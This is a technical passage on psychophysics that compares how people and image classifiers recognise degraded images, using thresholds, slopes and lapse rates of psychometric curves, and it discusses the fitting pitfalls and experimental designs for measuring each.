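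*Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 people with 24 models on the same images, which were 7 to 100% visible in eight levels. Randomly placed circles covered the rest. People saw each image for 200 ms, followed by a mask. The published accuracies are averages over the seven occluded levels, although thresholds could be fitted to the data. Several models, most of them trained on images paired with text, scored higher than people, but no model agreed with people about which categories were hard as closely as people agreed with each other. Many models trained only on images tended to answer "clock" or "bottle", probably because the circles resembled parts of these objects. A fixed guess rate for each category would be wrong for such models, as it was for the network that answered "bottle" in heavy noise.

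One explanation for why people cope well with occlusion is that feedback connections let the brain fill in or reinterpret what is hidden. Coggan and Tong cite experiments, including those of Tang and colleagues in 2018, in which people did worse when a mask interrupted this processing and networks did better when they had feedback loops. But CORnet-S has such loops, and it still did much worse than people. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* notes that few studies have compared networks with and without feedback that were otherwise similar and fully trained on occluded images. Without such training, a difference in thresholds could come from inexperience with occlusion as well as from the missing feedback.

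### Practised and unpractised people

People's thresholds also change with experience. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (Jang and Tong, 2025), 20 people completed 800 training trials over four sessions of about an hour each. In every trial, a new photograph emerged from pixel noise, and the observer stopped it, named the object and learned whether the answer was right. Before and after training, the researchers measured each person's threshold with 48 brief presentations of new photographs, using an adaptive procedure that picks the next noise level from the answers so far. The threshold was the SSNR at 57% correct, so it cannot be compared directly with thresholds at 50%.

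People's thresholds fell significantly. They had never seen the test photographs before, so they must have learned something more general than how particular pictures look in noise.

The image-level thresholds from 2021 come from almost the same procedure, with 800 photographs, four sessions and feedback after each trial. Those 20 people probably also improved with practice, so their thresholds mix unpractised and practised performance.

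Six networks trained on noisy versions of the same 800 photographs had lower thresholds than people had before practice, but did not differ significantly from people after practice. VGG-19 had earlier outperformed all 20 people, but it had trained on 20,800 photographs with the same kinds of noise as in the test, while the people had no such preparation. With similar practice, the networks' advantage seems to shrink or disappear, although a comparison of six networks with 20 people could easily miss a small difference.

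A second experiment tested what people had learned. Sixteen people practised only with animals and another 16 only with objects such as jeeps and teapots, for 400 trials each. Both groups improved only on the categories they had practised, so they had apparently learned what those categories look like in noise rather than how to ignore noise in general.

Standard networks trained on only one of the two groups of categories improved on both, but more on the one they had trained on. The researchers then trained the networks on mild noise first, with SSNR levels between 0.6 and 1, until their performance matched that of unpractised people. After that, training on heavier noise improved recognition only in the trained categories, as it had with people. This suggests that adults already have the general skill before the experiment, perhaps from years of seeing things in rain, at dusk and through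 dirty windows.

It is fairer to compare a model trained on the test noise with people who have practised on the same categories, and a model that has never seen that noise with unpractised people. Even then, a network trained only on clear photographs is at a disadvantage, because it lacks people's everyday experience of poor visibility. If it falls short of the human threshold, the cause may be its training images rather than its design. One way to find out which is to train the network on mild noise first, as Jang and Tong did, and then compare how much it and people gain from the same further practice.

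## Slope and what makes recognition fall steeply or gradually

Two psychometric curves can have the same threshold but significantly different slopes, as Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005) point out in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*.

### Internal noise and the transducer

The classical account of slope comes from much simpler tasks than naming objects, such as picking which of two striped patches has the higher contrast. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) models this task with a transducer that turns each contrast into an internal signal. Random noise then raises or lowers each signal. The observer picks the patch with the larger resulting signal, and is wrong whenever the noise reverses the order of the two signals.

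If the internal signal is proportional to contrast, the psychometric curve has the same shape as the cumulative distribution of the noise, and halving the noise doubles the slope. If the signal grows with the square of contrast, doubling the contrast quadruples the signal. The curve is then steeper for the same amount of noise, because the observer goes from mostly guessing to mostly right over a narrower range of contrasts.

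May and Solomon prove that the exponent β of a fitted Weibull function, which sets its steepness on a logarithmic axis, is approximately the product of a noise factor and a transducer factor. For Gaussian noise, the noise factor is about 1.3. If one of the two patches is blank and the signal grows as a power of contrast, the transducer factor equals that power. In the published experiments they collected, β had a median of about 1.4 when both patches were clearly visible, and it rises to around 3 when one is blank. With Gaussian noise, a β of 3 would need a power of about 2.3, so a steep curve does not necessarily mean low noise in the observer.

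A psychometric curve can also be shallow because the observer changes during the experiment, so that the curve combines several steeper ones. *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts* shows that the fitted slope is too shallow if the threshold drifts during testing. Allowing for a steady drift helps, but an irregular drift still flattens the curve. In simulations based on a ferret listening for faint sounds, *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* found that a strong influence of one trial on the next flattened the curve much as noisier hearing would.

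### Pooling images that differ in difficulty

In object recognition, the threshold changes from trial to trial for a more obvious reason: each trial shows a different image. How much does this flatten the curve?

Let x be the stimulus level, with larger values meaning a clearer image, and ignore guesses and lapses for now. Suppose that image i has the threshold μ_i, and that the observer recognises it with probability Φ((x − μ_i)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is equivalent to saying that the observer recognises the image whenever

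x + e > μ_i

where e is a random disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, new on every trial. Now suppose the experimenter picks images at random from a collection whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. We can rewrite the condition as

x > μ_i − e

The right-hand side is the difference between two independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + τ². The probability that x exceeds it is the pooled curve:

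F(x) = Φ((x − μ)/√(σ² + τ²))

The curve's gradient at the midpoint is about 0.4/√(σ² + τ²). If the guess rate γ and lapse rate λ are the same for all images, the gradient is multiplied by 1 − γ − λ, as before.

Suppose a person has σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.10 on the SSNR scale, and a deterministic classifier, which sees each image with one fixed noise pattern, has σ = 0 and τ = 0.112. If both have an average threshold of 0.30, their pooled curves are the same, because √(0.05² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.112 for the person. The table compares the pooled curves with the results for a single image whose threshold is also 0.30.

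| SSNR | All images, either observer (% correct) | One image, person (% correct) | One image, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19 | 2 | wrong |
| 0.25 | 33 | 16 | wrong |
| 0.30 | 50 | 50 | switches to right |
| 0.35 | 67 | 84 | right |
| 0.40 | 81 | 98 | right |

With these numbers, the person's internal noise accounts for only a fifth of the variance, so the pooled slope depends more on the choice of photographs than on the person. Removing the internal noise would make the person's pooled curve just 12% steeper, while using photographs whose thresholds vary half as much (τ = 0.05) would make it 58% steeper.

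For the classifier, the pooled curve is the cumulative distribution of its image thresholds, so a steep curve means it stops recognizing most images at about the same level of damage. This could happen, for example, if it relies on the same kind of fine detail in all of them. The steepness can't be a sign of low internal noise, because a deterministic classifier has none.

Averaging over people adds another source of spread. If individuals' average thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.05, the group's curve will be about 9% shallower than a typical member's. Plotting people's average curve against a single network's therefore makes human recognition appear to fall slightly more gradually than it does for a typical person.

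### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that σ is the same for every image. If an observer is also less consistent on the hard images, no single value of σ describes that observer, and the pooled curve rises quickly at first and then approaches its upper limit slowly.

It also assumes the thresholds follow a normal distribution. Suppose half of a classifier's thresholds lie close to 0.2 and half close to 0.5, each group with a standard deviation of 0.03. Accuracy then climbs steeply to 50%, stays there between about 0.3 and 0.4, and climbs steeply again. A single S-shaped function would slope gently through the plateau, where the true slope is almost zero, and would miss both steep parts. Testing only a few widely spaced levels might not reveal the poor fit.

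Finally, each image must have exactly one threshold. An image doesn't if the classifier switches between right and wrong answers more than once as the blur increases, misclassifies even the clear image, or favours the image's category in pure noise.

### Telling the two causes apart

Repeating trials can show how much of the spread comes from the observer and how much from the images. Suppose an experimenter shows each image twice, at the level where the observer is right half the time, and counts how often the two outcomes match. Under the assumptions above, the person in the example would be right both times or wrong both times on about 80% of images. Someone with the two values swapped (σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.05) would have the same pooled curve, but their outcomes would match on only about 56% of images. The classifier's outcomes would match on every image.

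Someone who has worked out that a grey smudge is a dog will probably see the dog the next time. Leaving many trials or several days between the two showings reduces this memory effect but may not remove it.

With noisy images, the experimenter can also choose whether to repeat the noise pattern.

| Second showing | What can change a person's answer | What can change a classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
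| Same image, same pattern | internal noise | nothing |
| Same image, new pattern | internal noise, pattern | pattern |
| New image | internal noise, pattern, image difficulty | pattern, image difficulty |

If a person's answers change about as often when a pattern is repeated as when a new one is shown, internal noise affects the answers more than the pattern does. A classifier tested with new patterns also has a σ above zero, but that σ comes entirely from the images.

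The most direct method is to fit a separate curve to each image. The slope of each curve gives σ for that image, and the spread of the thresholds gives τ. Jang and colleagues collected the data needed for this from two versions of VGG-19, with 1,000 noisy presentations per image, but they reported only the thresholds. Their statistics still give a hint about τ, because a regression slope divided by the correlation equals the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations. For the thresholds of people and the standard network, this ratio is 0.29/0.24, or about 1.2. For people and the noise-trained network, it is about 1.4. Image thresholds therefore seem to vary by broadly similar amounts in people and networks, although the thresholds come from rather different tasks.

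Doing the same for one person would take 800,000 trials. A realistic experiment would use a few dozen images, or divide the trials among many people, in which case differences between people would add to σ.

### Do people degrade gradually and models abruptly?

Many researchers describe human recognition as declining gradually and network recognition as collapsing. Jang and colleagues, for instance, reported a "precipitous drop" in most networks' accuracy as SSNR fell from 0.6 to 0.4, a range in which people did much better.

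Such a drop can reflect the threshold alone. Suppose a person has an average threshold of 0.25 and a model has one of 0.50, and their pooled curves have the same spread of 0.10. Between 0.6 and 0.4, the model falls from 84% to 16% and the person only from nearly 100% to 93%. The slopes are identical, but the person's accuracy drops at lower values. In the actual experiment, people's accuracy in pixel noise also had to fall from 50% at an SSNR of 0.255 to chance at an SSNR of zero, which isn't obviously gradual.

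A gradual decline can be a disadvantage. If two observers have the same threshold, the one with the shallower curve makes more mistakes on slightly damaged images. At 0.1 above the threshold, an observer with a spread of 0.05 gets 98% right, while one with a spread of 0.15 gets only 75%. People do well under light damage because they have a good threshold and few lapses, and a shallow slope would lower their accuracy there.

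#### A network trained on simulated infant vision

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tried to make networks' recognition fall more gradually as images degrade, as people's does. Newborns see poorly, and their vision sharpens over years. The team collected measurements of visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. They then degraded a network's training images to match each age in turn. In the version they tested most, one pass through the training images represented two months of life.

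To simulate acuity, they blurred the images. An acuity of 20/600, meaning that someone sees at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600, corresponds to a Gaussian blur of about 9 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. For contrast sensitivity, they split each image into its spatial frequencies and deleted the components too weak for the simulated age. For colour, they mixed the image with a grey copy of itself. A baseline network with the same design, ResNet-50, trained on images without this sequence of degradations. Both networks also trained with the usual random alterations, so even the baseline's training included some blurred images.

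The researchers tested both networks on objects and faces under increasing Gaussian blur and compared them with 20 people from a 2021 experiment by Jang and Tong. The baseline's accuracy dropped sharply, while the developmentally trained network's accuracy stayed much higher and roughly followed the human data. They also tested 16 other types of image damage at five severity levels. At high severity, developmental training roughly doubled accuracy under noise, blur and bad weather, and raised it three- to fourfold for quality defects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. When they trained networks on one aspect of development at a time, contrast sensitivity contributed most to these gains. Acuity helped with some kinds of blur but did little against noise or weather.

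Lu and colleagues compared plotted curves of accuracy at each level but did not report fitted psychometric functions, so they give no slopes. The curves show that the trained network tolerates far more blur and comes close to human accuracy at the levels tested, although the blur comparison used only one trained copy of each network. It remains unclear from the curves whether training made the decline more gradual or only shifted it to higher levels of degradation. Shifting a curve by half its spread, with no change in slope, can raise accuracy from 16 to 31% at one level and from 2.3 to 6.7% at another. A better threshold alone would therefore produce large relative gains at high severity.

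#### Studies that came close to comparing slopes

There appears to be no published study that fits and reports slopes for both people and image classifiers as blur, noise or occlusion increases. Several had the necessary curves, or nearly so, and used them for something else:

- In their 2017 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found the 50% level by drawing a straight line between the two nearest data points, which gives a threshold without a fitted curve.
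- De Cesarei and colleagues listed only the thresholds of their Weibull fits. They described the networks' curves as shifted relative to people's, which suggests a difference in position, though it says little about slope.
- *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) fitted logistic functions, with a parameter for steepness, to models that recognise the same individual in different pictures. It treats the midpoint as the parameter of interest.
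- In October 2026, Zhu and Baldwin published *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, in which 20 people and 24 networks identified four letters hidden in noise or broken into displaced fragments. The fits left both threshold and slope free, but the comparison used only thresholds. In noise, people tolerated about half as much as the networks, all of which had trained on such letters.

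Two other studies report slopes for both people and classifiers, but on different axes. Hu and colleagues found steeper curves for most classifiers than for people on a scale from duck to rabbit. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy rises with response time in *SATBench*. They asked 148 people to name objects in clear, noisy or blurred images when they heard a beep, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the image appeared. They compared these people with networks that can give an answer before finishing their computation. They measured steepness as the average curvature of a fitted Weibull function.

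People's curves were almost equally steep in every noise and blur condition. The curve for one network, MSDNet, was much steeper than people's, and the curve for another, SCAN, was much shallower. The journal version, *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, concludes that machines' curves are generally steeper and that their steepness varies 2- to 100-fold across conditions, although one network resembled people.

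This partly supports the idea that people's curves are more gradual and more consistent, but it concerns time pressure, not image damage. A network's processing steps also have no natural equivalent in milliseconds, so the researchers matched its five steps to the five beep times and added a point at chance level for step zero. If a network is already accurate at its first step, this added point probably accounts for much of the steepness.

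There is strong evidence that many networks fail earlier than people, at least when the networks weren't trained on damaged images. It is still unclear whether they also fail more steeply, and the answer could depend on the scale used to measure the damage, as the examples with different noise scales showed.

### Why a slope takes more trials than a threshold

The slopes are probably missing partly because they are hard to measure. If an observer follows the pooled curve in the table and is tested 100 times at an SSNR of 0.25 and 100 times at 0.35, the expected scores are 33% and 67%. The average of the two scores locates the threshold with a standard error of about 0.01 in SSNR. The difference between them gives the slope, but that difference is 35 percentage points with a standard error of 6.6 points, so the slope is uncertain by 19%.

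A threshold difference of 0.28, the size of the gap between people and standard networks in pixel noise, is about 20 times its standard error with this design. Detecting a 20% difference in slope between two observers at even two standard errors would take nearly 1,500 trials per observer.

The placement of the levels matters as much as the number of trials. If the same 200 trials are at 0.29 and 0.31, the threshold is about as precise as before, but the expected gap shrinks to 7 points with a standard error of 7, so the slope is practically unknown. Adaptive procedures tend to cluster trials in this way because they move towards the threshold after each answer. Kuss and colleagues advise against using such trials to estimate a whole curve. Jang and Tong's adaptive procedure suited their aim of measuring the effect of practice, but it makes their data a poor source of slopes.

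Estimating the slope reliably takes some easy levels as well as levels on both sides of the threshold. The Palamedes Toolbox guide *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* gives an example with 3,000 simulated trials, 600 at each of five levels. The simulated observer had a slope parameter of 1 and never lapsed, but was right on only about 85% of trials at the easiest level. The best fit had a slope of 1.27 and a lapse rate of 6.6%. Curves with quite different slopes and lapse rates were almost identical within the tested range, because a steep curve that flattens early looks much like a gentler one that keeps rising. The difference shows only with clearer stimuli. The guide recommends spending some trials on stimuli so clear that any error is almost certainly a lapse.

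The human data that Jang and colleagues collected in 2021 meet most of these requirements. Eight of the ten noise levels were spaced only 0.05 apart, from 0.05 to 0.4, where most of the decline takes place. The researchers set the highest level at 0.75 because accuracy had levelled off there in a pilot study. The data are public, so anyone could refit the curves of people and networks and compare the slopes.

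## Lapse rate and errors on clear images

A fitted slope also depends on how the fit handles errors on perfectly clear stimuli. Wichmann and Hill define a lapse as an error that does not depend on the stimulus. For example, an observer may blink and miss the picture, press the wrong key or answer too late.

Not every mishap leads to an error, because an observer who misses the picture may still guess right. If mishaps occur on a share m of trials, and the observer is right on a share k of those, the lapse rate is

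λ = m(1 − k)

Someone who blinks and guesses on 4% of trials has a λ of 2% in a two-choice task and 3.75% in a task with 16 choices. Someone who gives no answer on 4% of trials has a λ of 4% in both tasks. Some authors use "lapse rate" for m instead of λ. In *Psychophysical measurements in children*, for instance, a lapse rate of 5% lowers the top of a two-choice curve to 97.5%.

### One error in 300 trials

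Wichmann and Hill use an invented observer to show how much one lapse can distort results. The observer performs a two-choice detection task in six blocks of 50 trials. At the highest stimulus level, 3.5, the observer answers the first 49 trials correctly but blinks on the last and guesses wrong, which lowers the score for that block from 100% to 98%.

| Weibull fit | Slope | Midpoint of F | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
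| Before the error | 1.045 | 1.45 | 0 |
| After the error, λ fixed at 0 | 0.560 | 1.36 | 0 |
| After the error, λ free | 1.062 | 1.42 | 0.014 |

With λ fixed at zero, one wrong answer nearly halves the slope. With λ free, the slope hardly changes. (The midpoints follow from the reported parameters, except that the second fit's α of 2.604 is probably a misprint for 1.604, the value that gives a slope of 0.560.)

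This happens because each wrong answer adds log(1 − ψ) to the log-likelihood, and this term becomes very negative as ψ approaches 1. Under the original curve, the chance of an error at level 3.5 is about one in 300 trillion, so a single error there adds −33. Under the flatter curve the chance is 0.2%, and the error adds only −6. That gain of 27 outweighs the poorer fit at the other levels. If λ can rise to 0.014 instead, the error adds about −4 and the rest of the curve can stay the same. An error at a level where the observer is right 75% of the time would add only −1.4, so lapses near the threshold have little effect on the fit.

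The example is extreme because its last level is far above the others. Wichmann and Hill simulated more ordinary experiments, with seven ways of placing six levels, lapse rates from 0 to 5%, and between 120 and 960 trials. Fixing λ at zero made the estimated slope up to 30% too shallow. The worst affected designs included levels where F was above 0.9, which are otherwise the most useful for estimating slopes. More trials narrowed the confidence interval without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. Fixing λ at a small value such as 0.02 worked only if the observer's true lapse rate was within about 0.01 of it.

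### Why the limit is 0.06

Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate λ vary, but only up to 0.06. Trained observers in their laboratory typically had lapse rates of 0 to 5%. They think an observer whose true lapse rate is above 6% needs more encouragement or, possibly, to be replaced.

The upper limit on λ also helps when there are no very clear stimuli. The data can then hardly separate λ from the slope, but the limit at least rules out the most implausible combinations of the two.

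With λ free within this range, Wichmann and Hill found thresholds and slopes to be "essentially unbiased" from about 480 trials. Prins, a psychologist at the University of Mississippi, tried and failed to replicate this in 2012. He found systematic biases in both, especially when an adaptive method chose the stimulus levels. The Palamedes Toolbox guide suggests adding trials with very clear stimuli and estimating a single λ across all of an observer's conditions. A single λ should suit a classifier tested on blur, noise and occlusion, provided that all three curves start from the same clear images.

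Even when the threshold and slope are accurate, the fitted λ is usually a poor estimate of how often someone lapses, because a session contains so few lapses. Wichmann and Hill accept this because they treat λ as a nuisance parameter. To compare the errors that people and classifiers make on clear images, it is better to count them directly. Over 160 clear trials, the measured error rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if the true rate is 2%. For a classifier tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard error is below 0.2 points even at an error rate of 16%.

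### Can a classifier lapse?

A standard classifier repeats its errors on clear images whenever it receives the same pixels. These errors therefore depend on the stimulus, unlike lapses in the strict sense, such as when a person blinks or presses the wrong key. They can occur because two categories look alike, because the photograph shows a bottle as well as the knife that the label names, or because the object appears from an unusual angle, such as a chair seen from above. Sometimes a correct answer is counted as an error because the label is wrong.

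On a curve pooled over images, these errors look the same as lapses. If a classifier misclassifies a share q of clear images, its accuracy levels off at 1 − q and the fit returns a λ close to q. A λ of 0.05 could mean that a person was inattentive on about one trial in 20, or that a classifier cannot recognise one image in 20. A break might help the person, but fixing the classifier's errors would require different training or better image labels. Training can also raise λ, as it did for the networks that Jang and colleagues trained only on heavy noise.

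People also make errors on clear images that are not lapses. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people made errors on 19.5% of noise-free, low-contrast photographs. Missed clicks, blinks and slips of the hand probably explain only a few percentage points of that rate. Most of the errors probably came from pictures that people could not identify in a fifth of a second. People's error rate can be about 11% even on undistorted photographs, so a lapse rate limit of 0.06 would be too low for many people in this kind of task, and for many models.

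Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, similarly distinguish true lapses from apparent ones in rats. They analysed choices by 152 rats that heard clicks from the left and the right and had to turn towards the side with more. A true lapse is a random choice unrelated to the clicks, while an apparent lapse is a deterministic choice that depends on the clicks but looks like a lapse after averaging over trials.

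In their model, recent choices and rewards give the rat a head start towards one side before it hears anything. Only strong contrary evidence can overcome a large head start. Averaging over trials with different head starts produces a curve that approaches its limit very slowly, and this long tail appears as a lapse rate in a logistic fit. On average, 17% of the rats' lapses varied with the previous trial and could therefore be only apparent lapses.

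Differences between images can have the same effect on a classifier's curve. If a noise experiment goes no higher than an SSNR of 0.75 and the classifier recognises some images only above 0.8, those images raise the fitted λ, even though the classifier would recognise them if they were clear. Including the clear images as a level fixes this.

### Fitting a model that makes many errors on clear images

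Suppose a classifier has a logistic curve with 16 categories, a midpoint of 0.30 on the SSNR scale, a slope of 5.0 at the midpoint of F and a λ of 0.16. The table shows its expected accuracy at six levels, and the best fit if λ cannot exceed 0.06.

| SSNR | True accuracy (%) | Fit with λ ≤ 0.06 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 92 |
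| 1.0 | 84 | 94 |

The fit with a limited lapse rate λ puts the midpoint at about 0.325 and the slope at about 3.6, which is 27% too low. The classifier therefore seems to tolerate less noise, and its accuracy seems to fall more gradually, than they really do. With 160 trials per level, the deviance would be about 36 even without chance scatter, so a goodness-of-fit test would reveal the problem, but many comparisons of people and models report no such test. Without a limit on λ, the fit to these accuracies recovers the true values.

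This kind of distortion has also occurred with real data. In Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, 17 rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow. The combined lapse rate at the two ends of the curve was 0.17 for flashes, 0.21 for clicks and 0.06 for both together. When the researchers fitted curves with lapse rates restricted to less than 0.1, the rats seemed to combine sight and sound better than is theoretically possible. When the lapse rates could vary freely between conditions, the curves fitted better and the rats' performance was indistinguishable from the theoretical optimum.

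The simplest remedy is to raise the upper limit on λ, for example to 0.5, and to use the same limit for people and models. This requires enough trials on clear images. For a classifier, one can instead measure the error rate on thousands of clear images and fix λ at that value. Wichmann and Hill's warning against a fixed λ hardly applies here, because the value is measured, not guessed. But the clear images must have the same contrast and colour as those in the experiment.

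Whatever the limit, reporting accuracy on clear images alongside the threshold and slope helps readers tell whether a low score under light blur comes from the blur or from images the model could not recognise even when clear. This is particularly important for thresholds at 50% correct, which depend on both λ and F.

One could also keep only images that both the person and the classifier recognise when clear. This excludes mislabelled images and objects the classifier never learned to identify, but it also changes the comparison in less obvious ways.

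Keeping only the images that a deterministic classifier recognises when they are clear divides its curve by 1 − q, if we ignore lucky guesses and images that it recognises only when degraded. The lapse rate falls from q to zero, while the threshold and slope of F stay the same. The human curve can change more. Suppose that 60% of the photographs show typical views and 40% show unusual ones. If the classifier recognises 95% of the typical and 60% of the unusual photographs when they are clear, keeping only those it recognises raises the share of typical views from 60% to 70%. If people recognise 90% of typical and 50% of unusual views at some level of noise, their accuracy at that level rises from 74% to 78%, although their vision has not changed.

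Selecting images by a classifier's answers makes its λ zero by construction, but selecting by people's answers does not make theirs zero, because people lapse. If someone misses a clear image because of a blink, the researcher drops an image that the person knows, and the person will blink just as often on the images that remain.

The shared set also shrinks as researchers add models. If five models each recognise 84% of clear images, all five will recognise the same 84% if they fail on the same images, but they will have only 42% in common if their errors are independent. The smaller the set, the less the curves reflect performance on unusual pictures, on which people and models may differ most.

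### Telling lapses from missing knowledge

Repeated showings offer the most direct test. Suppose that an observer always fails on a share q of clear images and recognises the rest, except for lapses at a rate ℓ. If e is the share of wrong answers in one showing and d is the share of images with wrong answers in both of two showings, then

ℓ = (e − d)/(1 − e)

q = 1 − (1 − e)/(1 − ℓ)

For example, if a person sees 1,000 clear photographs twice and gets 80 wrong each time, 60 of them both times, then e = 0.08 and d = 0.06. The person therefore lapses on about 2.2% of trials and cannot recognise about 6.0% of the images. If all the errors were lapses, only about six images would be wrong both times. A deterministic classifier would get the same 80 wrong both times, so its ℓ is zero. The calculation assumes that the person doesn't remember the first showing. It also counts an image that the person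 recognises half the time as partly a lapse, so ℓ is better treated as an upper estimate.

The wrong answers also help distinguish lapses from confusion between categories. Someone who blinks and guesses should choose among the other categories more or less at random. If most of the errors are cats called dogs, they are unlikely to be lapses and more likely come from difficulty telling the two apart.

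Researchers can also estimate lapses from catch trials, which are very easy trials mixed in with the others. In object recognition, a clear photograph may not be easy enough, because it can show an odd view or have a wrong label. Pictures that nearly everyone in an earlier group named correctly would be a safer choice.

A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to an identical image, so one can instead test it on copies shifted by a few pixels, for example 20 of each clear photograph. If the classifier is wrong on all 20, it probably confuses the category or has never learned that view, unless the label is wrong. If it is wrong on only two, it can recognise the object, and the error depends on minor details of the pixels. Such an error is more like a lapse, although the stimulus still causes it. The shifts also roughly mimic how a person's gaze lands in a slightly different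 place each time.

An experimenter can ask a vision-language model the same question about the same image several times, each in a new conversation. At a temperature above zero, the formula for two showings applies. A wrong answer that never changes suggests missing knowledge or a misunderstood question. If the answer changes, the error may come from the random choice of words. Comparing easy and difficult images can show whether these random errors behave like lapses. A true lapse rate is the same for both, while random word choice should cause more errors on images for which the model assigns substantial probability to several answers. Answers that name no category on the list are worth counting separately, because they are similar to a person's missing click.

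Random sampling can create lapses that the model itself would not make. In the duck–rabbit study, Hu and colleagues fitted this function:

P(rabbit) = λ + (1 − 2λ) F

This allows for the same lapse rate at the duck end and the rabbit end. The simulated answers were random draws, so a classifier with a score of 98% for "rabbit" would answer "duck" on 2% of them. The slope also includes the factor 1 − 2λ, so an error in λ affects the slope directly. The data contained little information about λ because each curve had few answers and no mixtures were close to a pure duck or rabbit.

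### Incentives and other causes of human lapses

Would people lapse less often if they had more to gain? Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives this from a model of a decision maker who can choose how carefully to look. The decision maker picks between two actions, left and right, and p(t) is the probability of choosing right at stimulus level t. With all levels equally common, the best curve p maximises

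∫ [u(t) p(t) − c p′(t)² / (p(t)(1 − p(t)))] dt

The first term is the expected reward, where u(t) is the reward for choosing right minus the reward for choosing left. The second is a penalty on information, weighted by c, which is large when the probability changes sharply between neighbouring levels. A perfect step from always left to always right would make this penalty infinite, so the best curve is a smooth S. The curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so some errors remain even at the easiest levels.

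Zhang then doubled the reward for a correct answer three times, simulated 100 choices at each of 19 levels, and fitted a logistic function with lapse rates at both ends.

| Reward | Upper lapse rate | Steepness (1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.209 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 0.096 | 9.1 |
| 80 | 0.031 | 11.6 |
| 160 | 0.009 | 15.8 |

No people took part, so the figures are theoretical predictions and don't measure how strongly real incentives affect lapses. The errors at the ends of the curve also aren't true lapses, because the decision maker chooses a level of accuracy that depends on the stimulus.

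Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Not all benefits are equal*, tested incentives on 30 people, though in a different kind of task. They had to press a key for a frequent kind of number or letter but not for a rare kind, which made up 10% of trials. The incentive changed every 20 trials. Without an incentive, they wrongly pressed the key on 32.7% of the rare trials. This fell to 21.4% when an error cost 20 cents, to 17.8% when correctly holding back earned 20 cents, and to 14.8% with both.

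These results support Zhang's prediction that higher stakes reduce errors on clear stimuli, but the error rates are not estimates of λ. The errors came from a habit of pressing, which has little effect when people choose among 16 categories. People also took about 20 ms longer to respond when money was at stake, so they may have traded some speed for accuracy.

Pisupati and colleagues argue that rats sometimes lapse because they deliberately try the less promising action to find out whether it is rewarded, so inattention may not be the main cause of lapses, at least in rats. To test this, they made the water reward on one side 1.5 times larger or smaller. If rats lapsed because they had missed the stimulus, they would be guessing without knowing which kind of trial it was, so the change should affect errors at both ends of the curve. Instead, a larger reward for choosing "fast" reduced errors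 only for the fastest stimuli, and a smaller reward increased errors for those stimuli. Each version of the experiment used only three rats.

Clumsiness probably did not explain the lapses either. On 6% of trials, a light showed the rats which side to choose, and they went to the wrong side about 1% of the time or less. On trials with only flashes or only clicks, their combined lapse rates were around 20%.

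Exploration could also contribute to people's errors. *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* found that higher rewards reduced people's random exploration in a learning task. It is less clear whether people explore this way when they name photographs.

An ordinary image classifier receives no information about the reward for a correct answer. If an experiment pays people for accuracy, their lapse rate may fall while the classifier's stays the same, and the gap between the two rates would then depend partly on the payment.

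## Whole curves compared with average accuracy

The threshold, slope and lapse rate each describe one part of a psychometric curve. Researchers can also compare two whole curves by looking at the difference in accuracy at every level. Suppose that people and two models name objects at five levels of blur, with these invented results:

| Level of blur | People (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
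| 1 (lightest) | 94 | 95 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 93 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 34 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 (heaviest) | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would rate both models as equal to people. Model A's accuracy is always within four points of people's. Model B makes over three times as many errors as people under the lightest blur, but recognises 40% of objects at a heavier blur level where people recognise 12%.

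The tie between people and model B also depends on which blur levels the experimenter chose. Without the heaviest blur, people average 72% and B averages 65%. Without the lightest blur, people average 51.5% and B averages 55%. Model A's average stays within a quarter of a percentage point of people's in both cases.

The choice of levels can change the ranking of real models too. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no lightly damaged images. Shen and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models, one trained only on photographs repainted in the style of artworks and the other also trained on ordinary photographs. The first scored higher on ImageNet-C, but the second had the higher average over the full range of noise.

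### Measuring the distance between two curves

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* uses a squared accuracy difference. At each level of each image set, one subtracts the model's accuracy from a person's and squares the result. The score is the average over levels, people and image sets:

accuracy difference = average of (person's accuracy − model's accuracy)²

With a single human curve, as in the table, model A gets (0.01² + 0.03² + 0² + 0.04² + 0²)/5 ≈ 0.0005 and model B gets about 0.035. The square roots give a typical gap of about 2 percentage points for A and 19 for B.

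The difference in average accuracy is only one part of this score:

mean squared difference = (difference in average accuracy)² + variance of the gap across levels

For A and B the first part is zero, so all of B's 0.035 comes from the second part, which no comparison of averages can detect.

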